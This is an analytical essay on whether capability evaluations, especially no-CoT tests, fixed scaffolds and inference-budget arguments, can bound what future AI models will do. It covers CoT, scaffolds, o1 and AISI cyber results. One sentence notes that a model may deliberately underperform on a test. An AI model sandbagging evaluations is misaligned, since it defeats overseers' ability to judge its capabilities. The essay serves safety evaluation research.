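In the last row, a correction factor would be too small by a factor of three after six months. However, the lower rows combine a recent rate with one fitted to all years since 2019, so they overstate the growth if no-CoT progress has also sped up recently.

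### Whether the comparison holds

Statistical uncertainty alone leaves some doubt about whether the ratio is growing, and how fast. At the fast end of its 95% interval, the no-CoT horizon doubles every 167 days, slightly faster than the 182 days for the horizon with CoT, so the ratio would not grow. If the horizon with CoT instead doubles every 131 days, as it has since 2023, the ratio would still grow, but would take about 600 days to double. At the slow end, the no-CoT horizon doubles every 691 days, and the ratio would double in about 250 days even against the 182-day trend. The ratio is most likely growing, but the figure of 355 days could easily be wrong by a wide margin.

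The most serious weakness of this comparison is that the two sets of tasks differ. The no-CoT horizon comes from many subjects and includes short questions, whereas METR tests mostly longer software work. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Dividing Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon by GPT-5.5's 3-minute no-CoT horizon gives 240, but that number is unsuitable as a correction factor because it mixes two models and two kinds of work. METR's page lists GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon, so it doesn't allow a comparison even for that model.

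Some evidence comes from question-and-answer tasks where models were allowed to reason. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, maths contests and software, with doubling times of two to six months. The shortest of these horizons is more than 15 times GPT-5.5's horizon without CoT, even though GPT-5.5 is a later model. The slowest doubling time, six months, is still faster than the 246 days that Ward and colleagues found in their fastest subject area. Software tasks are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

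Tools are harder to set aside, because part of the growth since GPT-4 must come from models getting better at using them. The ratio therefore combines the gains from CoT and tools, so the 355 days do not measure the growth of the CoT gain alone, which could be slower. This makes little difference to a developer who wants to know how a fully equipped successor will perform, because a test without any scaffold leaves out both gains.

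Model estimates of human times could distort the trend only if the errors changed with difficulty. If Claude Opus 4.7 had put every time at half its true value, each horizon would be half as long, but the doubling time would be the same. For a true doubling time of 182 days to be measured as 373, a question that took people four times as long as another would have to be estimated to take only about twice as long. The trend stayed roughly the same when Ward and colleagues used only questions with measured human times, though this left them with less data. The o3-mini token counts, which involve no human times, showed similarly slow growth. Estimated times are therefore unlikely to have produced the gap, but they do make it less certain that GPT-5.5's horizon is three minutes rather than two or five.

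Forced short answers are unnatural for reasoning models, and Ward and colleagues accept that this could lower their estimates, which they call a lower bound on what models can do without visible reasoning. Because the problem affects recent models most, it could make the no-CoT trend look slower than it is. The effect would have to be very large to explain the whole gap, since the no-CoT horizon would now be about 25 minutes instead of 3 if it had doubled every 182 days in the three years since GPT-4. By comparison, repeating the question in Greenblatt's maths tests lengthened the horizon only by a factor of 1.3, though nobody can rule out that further training on immediate answers would do much more.

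The reason for a low no-CoT score matters less for capability thresholds. A developer who forbids written reasoning will get the low score whether the model can't reason silently or just handles the format badly, so a correction factor has to account for both. Better elicitation without CoT would narrow the gap, but only for developers who used it in their own tests.

Memorised facts, by contrast, can make the gap look smaller than it is. A model may need no reasoning to answer a question that takes a person ten minutes if it saw the answer in training, but its success still counts as ten minutes' worth in the logistic fit. Ward and colleagues say that their benchmarks include some factual recall, so the horizon tracks reasoning imperfectly. Removing the memorised questions would shorten the no-CoT horizon and, since newer models have probably memorised more, slow its growth. Both changes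 would widen the gap. Reasoning that slips into the answers despite the ban, for instance in code comments, would also inflate the no-CoT horizon. However, memorised solutions can inflate the horizon with tools too, so the net effect on the gap is uncertain.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) criticizes the other half of the ratio, arguing that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what models can do in real work. It cites internal company figures showing that models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after Naam's own adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the benchmark trend were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than those estimates implied, according to Naam.

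If Naam is right, the ratio may be much smaller and grow more slowly for messy research work than for benchmark tasks. That would matter for a threshold on automated AI research. This possibility is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an attacker can check whether an exploit works, and models have improved fastest on tasks where a program can check success.

A cleaner comparison would give the same questions to each generation of models without CoT, with CoT, and with tools. The runs without CoT should be practical, since Ward and colleagues say their questions need little computation. They also recommend that companies track no-CoT horizons routinely. The runs with CoT would take more compute and need harder questions than Greenblatt's, because Claude Opus 4.5 could already solve most of those with reasoning, which leaves later models little room to improve.

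## How much better elicitation adds to a model already tested

In *RSPs are pauses done right* (October 2023), Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic, defended policies that let a company scale up its models only as far as evaluations allow. He claimed that developers can test capabilities reliably with fine-tuning and careful engineering. David Krueger strongly disagreed in a comment that November. He wrote that new elicitation techniques, such as chain of thought, arrive frequently and unpredictably, and that a system built around a model can do far more than the model alone. He doubted that developers' ability to fine-tune a model or look inside it would make up for competing "against the entire world's ingenuity".

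Hubinger replied within hours. He conceded that he had probably put his claim too strongly, but gave three reasons to think the problem was "not that bad":

- Scaffolds added little compared with scaling, and CoT in particular didn't help much on most tasks.
- Evaluators could directly test the abilities that would make scaffolds work better, such as a model's ability to correct its own errors.
- A developer could keep its largest model in-house, or share it only with a few partners whose scaffolds it could test.

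Each of these can be right or wrong regardless of the others.

### Measuring gains in training compute

Comparing scaffolds with scaling requires a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). Suppose a model trained with compute *C* reaches a score *p*\* with the help of some enhancement, and a model without the enhancement would need compute *C*′ to reach the same score. Then

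CEG = *C*′ / *C*.

On school maths problems, for example, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model scored 29.9% with chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored 17.9% without it. All the PaLM models trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute is proportional to their size. The larger model therefore used nearly nine times the compute and still scored lower, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) from CoT is about 9 or more.

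A more exact figure would require extrapolation. Without CoT, the score rose by 8.3 points between the two sizes, and CoT added 20.3 points to the smaller model. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the CEG is about 9^(20.3/8.3), or roughly 200. This estimate is unreliable because it comes from two data points and is large mainly because scaling raised the no-CoT score so little. Davidson and colleagues warn of this problem. The same method gave them a CEG of 1.2 million for one combination of techniques on a maths benchmark.

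Most of the enhancements surveyed had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 5, and many were above 20. Toolformer, a model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, improved on factual questions as much as it would have with more than 20 times the training compute, but it did not improve at translation. Generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and letting a trained verifier choose one had a CEG of more than 26. Fine-tuning for an enhancement typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, although some techniques increased the compute needed to run the model 100-fold.

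The team estimated that GPT-4 took about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so a typical enhancement was worth about one model generation on the tests where it helped. Anthropic estimated that computation was growing 4.2-fold a year, and at that rate a CEG of 9 corresponds to a year and a half of scaling. Hubinger's claim that scaffolds add little compared with scaling was therefore doubtful for some tasks even when he made it.

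The survey probably overstates the typical gain. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their figures from other papers. Many of those papers introduced the techniques they tested and may have used tests that favoured them. Many enhancements also help with only one kind of task, whereas larger training runs improve performance on a wide range. When the team repeated the calculation for chain-of-thought prompting with Anthropic's models from the faithfulness study, the gain was smaller. Eli and Joel later tried to forecast compute-equivalent gains in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, but warned that their work involved a lot of guesswork.

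### What scaffolds add

METR (2024) measured the gains on 195 fairly easy agent tasks. With the same simple scaffold, the raw pretrained GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of tasks and the June 2023 release on 30%, so most of the agent's ability came from OpenAI's post-training. METR then spent considerable effort on better prompts, more tools and a trained reward model that chose the best of eight possible actions at every step. This raised the score to 38%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Switching the best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 added about as much as OpenAI's post-training had.

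METR's results are some of the best support for Hubinger's view of scaffolds. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once it has been competently fine-tuned to act as an agent. But METR still expected substantial room for improvement, and it could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's public interface. Two popular open-source scaffolds performed noticeably worse than METR's simplest one, so a careless choice of scaffold can easily lower a score.

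More recent comparisons have found differences of varying size. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the organisation's general scaffolds with two specialised coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. When the researcher resampled the results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's scaffold in 50.7% of samples, effectively a tie, while GPT-5 did better in Codex in only 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

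By contrast, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found large differences between scaffolds. It tested five recent models in three scaffolds on tasks that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In the simplest scaffold, the model alternates between thinking and acting. The other two make it plan first, and one of these also has a separate role for checking progress. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds, or by 14 points if runs that crashed because of a software fault counted as failures. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points.

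On the harder tasks, Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds than Anthropic's smaller models did, contrary to Starace's prediction that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. The simplest scaffold also had different tools, so structure alone may not explain the gap. Reasoning modes were off throughout, which could make a planning step more valuable than it would be for a model that already reasons at length.

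Coding benchmarks show similar variation. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares the effect of changing scaffolds with that of changing models. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 in one scaffold raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds, a 20-point difference that is almost as large as the 24-point gain from the newer model. For Opus 4 and 4.5 the range was only about 4 points, though higher scores also leave less room for scaffolds to differ.

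Some of the variation is noise. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 27 points, but the test had only 15 tasks. Rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 with identical settings moved its score by 13 points.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that a scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score. Suppose a model solves 50 out of 100 tasks with each of two scaffolds, and 35 of the solved tasks are the same. A tester who compares totals will see no difference, but an attacker who can try both scaffolds can solve 65 tasks.

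The results are fairly consistent with each other if most of the gain comes from replacing a poor scaffold with a competent one. METR found little difference among competent scaffolds. If this explanation is correct, Hubinger was roughly right about scaffolds for models that testers have already elicited well. His argument doesn't justify relying on a no-CoT evaluation, which leaves out the most basic help a model can have.

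### From GPT-4o to o1

These recent comparisons changed the scaffold but not the model's weights. The largest gain in METR's 2024 experiment had come from training, and six months later OpenAI announced o1, a model with a new kind of training. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) attributes o1's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning that taught it to use its chain of thought productively, and compares it with GPT-4o on the 2024 AIME maths contest.

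| How the model answered | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One attempt** | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| **Most common of 64 answers** | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |

When a trained scoring function chose among 1,000 of o1's answers, the result rose to 93%. (Elsewhere in the announcement, OpenAI gives GPT-4o's score as 12% rather than 9.3%, which makes little difference here.)

In the summer of 2024, a no-CoT evaluation would have been the least informative test of how much better GPT-4o could become at competition maths with better elicitation. OpenAI did not publish a no-CoT score for the AIME, but no-CoT scores on Greenblatt's easier problems barely rose from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1. A no-CoT test would therefore probably have shown almost no progress, even after the new training had succeeded.

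Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step would probably not have helped much either. The announcement doesn't give the prompt behind the 9.3%, but chat models of that time usually wrote out their working on maths problems, so step-by-step reasoning had probably contributed to that score already. A tester could have measured GPT-4o's gain from such reasoning exactly and still failed to predict its successor's performance, because the gain depends on how well each model has learned to reason in writing.

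Taking the most common of 64 answers would have raised the estimate to 13.4%. A cautious developer might have doubled this to 27% to allow for unknown techniques. The preview version of o1 scored 45% in a single attempt, and the full version scored 74%.

Counting a problem as solved if any of the 64 answers was right might have given a better warning. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, but the right answer will rarely be the most common one. Reinforcement learning needs some right answers to reward, so problems that a model solves occasionally are natural candidates for improvement.

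OpenAI did not publish this score for GPT-4o, and the other two scores leave a wide range of possible values. The score must be at least 13.4%, since an answer has to appear before it can win a vote. It would be nearly 100% if GPT-4o had the same 9.3% chance of solving every problem. Even a known value would only have shown what share of the problems seemed within reach, and training may also teach a model to solve problems it has never solved before.

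The improvement was also uneven. On PhD-level science questions, accuracy rose from 40.2% to 64.7% in chemistry, but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* notes that o1 scored modestly on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with its results in maths and programming. An allowance large enough to cover the improvement on the AIME would have been far too large for most other tests.

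The new training also left room for gains from elicitation. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and tested it on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With 50 submissions per problem, the limit for human contestants, it scored 213 points and ranked in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions, it scored 362 points, above the threshold for a gold medal.

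The step to o1 may not count as better elicitation of an existing model. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* supports calling it elicitation, noting that reinforcement learning on some maths problems can teach a base model to write a full chain of thought. But OpenAI's announcement doesn't establish that GPT-4o and o1 share a base model, so different pretraining could explain part of the improvement. The distinction matters less to a developer judging a successor model, because the successor may have both new pretraining and new post-training.

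In Hubinger's defence, he was writing about the scaffolds of the time, and he wanted evaluators to fine-tune models before testing them. Fine-tuning GPT-4o well enough could in principle have revealed what reasoning training would add, but the evaluators would have had to invent o1's training method first. Krueger's point that techniques arrive unpredictably fits this case better. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* described o1-preview as easily the biggest jump in reasoning since the original GPT-4, after a series of models that improved only incrementally. Chain of thought, which Hubinger had used as his example of a small gain, was central to that jump.

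### Testing error correction separately

Hubinger's idea of testing error correction directly has a good argument behind it. If a model gets each step of a 30-step task right 80% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result, its chance of success depends heavily on how many of its mistakes it notices and fixes.

| Mistakes repaired | Steps right after repairs | Success on the whole task |
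|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.1% |
| Half | 90% | 4% |
| Four in five | 96% | 29% |

An end-to-end test with 20 such tasks would probably record no successes for the model in the first row and at most one or two for the model in the second. A direct test of error correction would show a rise from zero to 50%, so on long tasks it could in principle give an earlier warning.

The history of o1 provides little evidence that this works in practice. OpenAI says reinforcement learning taught the model to recognise and correct its mistakes and to try a different approach when the current one fails. If GPT-4o was weak at this, a test of its error correction would have been reassuring for the same reason as its low AIME score. The new training improved error correction and maths together. Testing o1 partway through training might have shown error correction improving first, but OpenAI's announcement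 contains no separate measurements of error correction.

Error correction also depends on the scaffold. Starace found that on the harder tasks, models recovered from mistakes more often in the structured scaffolds than in the simple one. METR describes a run in which Opus 4.5, working in Claude Code, made a four-step plan and identified its solution as poor only at the last step, then submitted it anyway instead of going back. Measuring error correction in one scaffold therefore raises the same elicitation problem as measuring performance on the whole task.

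A no-CoT evaluation can hardly test error correction, because a model can't reread and repair working it hasn't written. Developers who want to use error correction as an early warning have to let the model reason in writing, or give it a flawed solution and let it respond at length.

Nobody has established that evaluators can break dangerous capabilities into parts and track each one. Open Philanthropy listed this as an open question in 2025, along with how reliably simple measures predict complex abilities. A model may also deliberately underperform on a test.

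### Restricting who can use the model

Hubinger thought his most important point was probably that developers could restrict deployment. He suggested, for example, that once a model passed a threshold for self-correction, its developer could allow its use only in settings where the developer could evaluate the scaffolds directly. This partly concedes Krueger's objection. If evaluators can't anticipate every scaffold, the developer has to limit the model to scaffolds the evaluators have tested.

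The approach can work while a model runs only on its developer's servers. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers monitor what users send and receive, and block risky enhancements as they appear. But limits on users do not stop the developer from improving its own model. The gains in o1 came from OpenAI's own research, so restricting access to GPT-4o would not have stopped its successor from exceeding the old test results.

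Restrictions fail almost completely once a model's weights are public. Anyone with suitable hardware can then fine-tune the model and put it in any scaffold, and the developer can't see what they do or withdraw the copies. Davidson and colleagues put the compute cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million. Fine-tuning at 0.01% to 1% of that would cost $5,000 to $500,000, not counting labour, which many groups could afford even if they could never train such a model. Theft has a similar effect, and *We're not ready* points out that if stolen weights became widely available, it would be hard to rule out the model becoming more dangerous later.

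Open models can also benefit from scaffolds that other companies build. In *AgencyBench* (2026), researchers moved several models from the benchmark's own scaffold to one published by Anthropic. On ten scenarios, the open-source models GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2 improved by 10.6% and 8.6%. The sample is small, and the researchers suspect that the two models' developers may have trained them to suit Anthropic's scaffold. Still, a developer that tested either model only in the original scaffold would have underestimated what users could do with it.

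An upper bound for an open model would have to cover every scaffold and training method that anyone invents for as long as people keep copies. For a base model released before September 2024, that includes the kind of reasoning training that produced o1. The developer can retest the model whenever a new technique appears, but if the model then crosses a threshold, it is too late to restrict access.

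## Whether a weaker model with reasoning shows what a stronger one will do

If written reasoning lets a weak model perform like a stronger one, a developer could use its current model to preview the next one. Two versions of this argument appeared in online debates in 2024. One, the order-of-appearance argument, is that people will see an ability in a weaker model that reasons before they see it in a stronger model that answers immediately. The other, the inference-budget argument, is that if a model fails at a task with 100 times the usual inference budget, its successor will fail with the usual budget, which would put an upper bound on the successor's abilities.

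### Which model shows an ability first

The order-of-appearance argument builds on the ceiling explanation, according to which chain of thought (CoT) lets each capable model do some tasks it can't do without CoT.

1. The present model can do a certain task with CoT.
2. Its successor can do the same task without CoT.
3. The developer builds the present model first, and people run it with CoT.
4. Therefore people see the ability first in the present model, with CoT.

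The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument's usefulness depends on how many tasks satisfy the first two. The PaLM scores reported by Wei and colleagues allow a rough check, because each model in that family used eight or nine times the training compute of the next smaller one. Each cell below gives the smaller model's score with CoT, then the larger model's score without it.

| Test | PaLM 8B with CoT, 62B without | PaLM 62B with CoT, 540B without |
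|---|---|---|
| **SingleOp** | 46.6% and 87.9% | 85.6% and 94.1% |
| **MultiArith** | 15.8% and 7.3% | 73.7% and 42.2% |
| **GSM8K** | 4.1% and 9.6% | 29.9% and 17.9% |

The smaller model did better in three of the six comparisons. It did worse in both comparisons on SingleOp, where problems take one step and the larger model hardly needed CoT. The 8-billion-parameter model also did worse on GSM8K because it was too weak to use CoT effectively. The argument is therefore strongest for multi-step tasks near the limit of the weaker model's ability.

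The premises seem more likely to hold for recent models. GPT-5.5 has a time horizon of about three minutes without chain-of-thought reasoning. GPT-4 had reached 3.5 minutes with reasoning and tools about three years earlier, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

This helps anyone who monitors a model's written reasoning, since a dangerous ability will probably appear first in a form they can read. It is much less useful for capability thresholds, because the argument compares the present model with CoT to the successor *without* CoT (see the table of four cells near the start). It has no premise about the successor with CoT, which is the model people will use. On GSM8K, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored lower than the smaller model when only the smaller one had CoT. When PaLM also had CoT, it scored 56.9%, almost twice the smaller model's 29.9%.

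The argument also doesn't bound the successor's performance without CoT. It applies only to tasks that fit both premises, and it doesn't show that every task does. The SingleOp scores show that a larger model can do better on a task even when only the smaller one uses reasoning.

The third premise also requires people to run the current model with reasoning. A developer that relies on no-CoT evaluations will see the current model fail and may not see the ability until it appears in the successor.

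### A hundred times the budget

The inference-budget argument has a more ambitious conclusion.

1. A model with 100 times the usual inference budget does at least as well as a model trained with 100 times the compute that has only the usual budget.
2. Testers can give the present model that larger budget on a dangerous task, and can check safely whether it succeeded.
3. The present model still fails.
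4. Therefore a successor trained with 100 times the compute will fail with the usual budget.

If the premises hold, training a larger model no longer risks producing a dangerous ability that nobody has seen before. Developers usually test a new model for weapons-related abilities before they have finished making it safe, so both the ability and the model are unfamiliar. Under the proposal, they would first see the ability in a model they had already studied, running slowly and at great expense. They could ask that model to design a weapon but not build it. The argument's proponent accepted that this would not be a guarantee, but thought it much safer than waiting for the successor.

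Unlike the order-of-appearance argument, this one applies to a successor that reasons, but only at one reasoning budget. It doesn't support no-CoT evaluations, because they have no reasoning budget to multiply. A tester could use the extra compute to sample more immediate answers to the same question, but none of them would contain a longer line of reasoning.

The argument depends almost entirely on premise 1. For that premise to hold, extra inference must replace extra training at a rate of at least one for one, over a factor of 100, on tasks that are very hard for the present model.

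### Board games and exchange rates

The cleanest measurement of this exchange comes from Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play it with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before each move, and the size of that search can differ between training and play. Jones varied the search size from 1 to 512 positions on the largest board.

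For every tenfold increase in training compute, an agent needed about 15 times less search to play equally well. At that rate, matching a hundredfold increase in training would take 15², or 225, times the search, and a search budget 100 times larger would match only about a 50-fold increase in training. Extra search can therefore substitute for extra training at a rate close to, but somewhat worse than, one for one.

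Each agent's playing strength also followed an S-shaped curve as its search grew, so it eventually levelled off, and more search could then no longer make up for less training. Hex is also unusually well suited to substituting search for training, because the program has the exact rules, can look ahead without error and can determine who has won. A language model planning an attack on a real network has none of these advantages.

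In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) extended Jones's analysis and compared it with other techniques. They expected the exchange rate between training and inference compute to vary with the kind of task.

| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
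| Tasks with sequential reasoning or separable parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks whose solutions are cheap to check, with many attempts | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

On reasoning tasks, then, a hundredfold budget would match a successor with 100 times the training compute only at the most favourable end of the estimate. The last row looks more promising because its range is large, but Villalobos and Atkinson had seen it only in programming and formal mathematics. They had little confidence in those figures, which they extrapolated from well outside the range of their data. On an easier set of maths problems, further attempts eventually stopped helping.

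They also could not measure the exchange for CoT itself. A tester in 2023 could switch CoT on or off but could not vary the amount, so there was no curve to fit. They nonetheless anticipated the 2024 argument by suggesting that evaluators use extra inference to preview abilities that would later become cheap and widely available, at least on some tasks. This is a sensible way to find abilities, but inferring their absence is harder, as the next experiment shows.

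### Hard questions

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a language model that had extra inference compute with one about 14 times larger that answered each question once. The comparison used 500 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition questions. The smaller model used its extra compute either to revise its answers repeatedly or to search among possible solutions using a verifier, a second model trained to judge each step.

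The comparison gave both models the same total compute, counting training as well as use. A model with *M* times as many parameters costs *M* times as much to train on the same text, and *M* times as much to run. If the smaller model spends all of that difference on inference, its inference compute rises by a factor of

*M* + 3(*M* − 1)/*R*,

where *R* is the number of tokens that the model will generate over its working life, divided by the number it was trained on. The 3 reflects the higher cost of processing a token in training. Putting *M* = 14 into the formula for the three values of *R* in the experiment gives the following budgets.

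| Use relative to training (*R*) | Smaller model's increase in inference compute |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | About 258 times |
| 0.79 | About 63 times |
| 22 | About 16 times |

Extra inference generally worked better than the larger model on easy questions. With the larger budgets, it often did better on medium-difficulty questions too, and sometimes on hard ones. But on the hardest questions it helped very little, and the larger model was the better use of compute. Snell and colleagues concluded that inference and pretraining compute are not exchangeable one for one.

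"Hardest" here means hardest for the smaller model. The researchers had it attempt each question 2,048 times and sorted the questions into five groups by how often it succeeded. Extra inference therefore substituted well for size on questions the smaller model could already answer fairly often, but poorly on those it almost never got right.

This is a serious problem for the inference-budget argument, because the argument starts from a failure. Suppose a model fails at a task despite 100 times the usual budget. The task may be so hard that the successor will fail too, but the failure also suggests that the task is one where a larger model helps and extra inference doesn't. A success would have given the developer early warning. The argument instead relies on failures for its bound, and they come from the tasks where premise 1 has the least support.

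One reason to discount the result somewhat is that the smaller model predates reasoning models. Snell and colleagues had to train it specially to revise its work because prompting alone was not enough, and they expected later models to use extra compute better. Results at the high end of their scale may therefore differ for a model trained to reason at length.

### Reasoning models

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) is a more recent attempt to measure how many extra tokens make up for less training compute. It came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. Ruiloba Portilla grouped published benchmark results by training compute and by the number of tokens the models used. On GPQA Diamond, the set of PhD-level science questions, the leading models in the lower-compute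 group needed 1.6 million tokens to match the leading models trained with ten times more compute, which used 111,300.

That is about 14 times as many tokens, close to the factor of 15 in Hex. (The post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, but this doesn't match its token counts.) The agreement may be partly luck. The groups contain models from different companies and years, which differ in much besides training compute, so this is far weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would provide.

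Ruiloba Portilla also compared two openly available models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger had nine times the training compute. Both can be set to low, medium or high reasoning effort, and more effort usually raised their scores. The larger model was ahead at every token budget, but which model gained more from extra reasoning depended on the test. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each additional token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller one's. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer-service roles, the smaller model gained more.

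The larger model tended to have the advantage on harder benchmarks, as in Snell and colleagues' experiment. No single exchange rate between extra reasoning and model size fits both tau2-bench and SciCode. A tester who calculated the rate on tau2-bench would greatly overestimate how much extra reasoning could help the smaller model on SciCode.

The most relevant comparison is between a small model at high effort and a large model at low effort. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) includes this comparison in a study of how easily people can monitor written reasoning. The company trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned a factor of 100, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning on maths, science and programming. A smaller model with more reasoning could roughly match a larger one with little reasoning, with a small loss of capability.

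This is the best support for premise 1 from recent models, because the models compared differed mainly in size and had the same reasoning training. But a bound has to hold without exception, so even a small shortfall matters. The tests resembled the training tasks, and OpenAI trained each model only once. OpenAI also compared average success rates, and equal averages don't show that the larger model will fail wherever the smaller one does.

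### Token budgets in cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models with very large inference budgets on cyberattack tasks, which are closer to the capabilities that thresholds cover. Success on these tasks is also easy to check, so they ought to favour the inference-budget argument.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports time horizons at an 80% success rate for two budgets. The lower row comes from a trend AISI fitted to the most advanced models, so it doesn't describe any one model.

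| | 2.5 million tokens per task | 50 million tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| **One recent frontier model** | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| **Current frontier** | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

With 20 times the budget, the recent model reached a horizon of four hours, twice the frontier model's horizon with the small budget. The inference-budget argument would have worked here, because a task too hard for the weaker model at 50 million tokens would probably have been too hard for the stronger one at 2.5 million. But when both had 50 million tokens, the stronger model's horizon was three and a half times as long. The weaker model's four hours would therefore have been a correct limit on its successor only until someone gave the successor a similar budget.

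AISI doesn't state how much training compute separates the two rows, so comparing them doesn't measure the exchange rate. More generally, though, AISI finds that newer models gain more from extra tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result from running up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. At large budgets, newer models usually solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. The gap between generations therefore tends to be greatest at large budgets, where it matters most for safety decisions.

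Over longer periods, a weaker model with a larger budget can fall short of even its successor's performance at the usual budget. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. A gain of 59% would have brought GPT-4o to 2.7 steps. AISI found that performance grew with the logarithm of the budget, so another tenfold increase would add about one more step, for a total of 3.7. A tester in 2024 who took 3.7 steps as the ceiling for later models would have been about six steps too low within eighteen months.

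This is an extrapolation across several generations of models rather than one, and it includes the change from chat models to reasoning models. But a developer looking ahead from GPT-4o could not have known that change was coming, and the argument was supposed to protect against such surprises.

### Objections to the argument

Critics raised some of these problems as soon as the argument appeared. One objected that no amount of inference compute would enable GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to solve AIME maths contest problems. The proponent replied that GPT-2 had never been trained to use CoT, and that a model of its size with such training might do surprisingly well. The critic answered that this would be a very different model, and that its reasoning training might use as much compute as the original training.

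This reply preserves the exchange rate between inference and training but undermines the bound. If it is right, extra inference can replace training only in a model that has learned to use it. The test then bounds the successor's capabilities only if the present model has already learned to use inference as well as its successor will. AISI's experience suggests that this is a strong assumption. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, larger inference budgets rarely changed results until late 2025, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Even a hundredfold budget would have done little for many of the earlier models, and their failures would have shown mainly that they were bad at long tasks.

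Another critic compared the models to people, arguing that if one person solves a problem in a month and another has failed after 20 years, 20 more years will probably not help. The proponent considered this unfair because returns to inference are logarithmic, and doubling a budget is a tiny step on a logarithmic scale. The right comparison would be between 100 months and 10,000 months, which is longer than anyone lives. The critic accepted the logarithmic scale but still expected performance to level off before that point.

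The evidence is divided on whether performance levels off. Each of Jones's agents levelled off, and Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns and eventual plateaus among models from every half-year he examined. But performance on AISI's simulated network attack had not levelled off at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected further gains beyond that, especially from recent models.

Either result is a problem for the argument. If the weaker model's score levels off, extra inference no longer replaces training, so premise 1 fails. If the score is still rising, it is only a lower bound on what the model could do with a bigger budget, so testers haven't yet established even the present model's limit. The argument works best between these cases, when the model has a useful range of budgets left and the successor is close enough to fall within it.

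A further objection concerned better designs. The proponent thought that if the Transformer is already about as good as such networks get, new designs would improve performance only by a constant factor. A critic replied that a constant factor can be enormous. If performance grows with the logarithm of compute, then

performance = log(*efficiency* × *training compute*) + log(*inference compute*),

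apart from constants. A design that is 100 times more efficient raises performance by exactly as much as 100 times more training compute, and it could arrive without any increase in spending. Known trends therefore indicate roughly the least progress to expect, not the most.

Measuring progress by effective compute deals with this in principle, because it counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. A developer could then choose a larger inference budget for the test. But the developer would have to know the size of the improvement in advance, and new methods for training models to reason are especially hard to predict.

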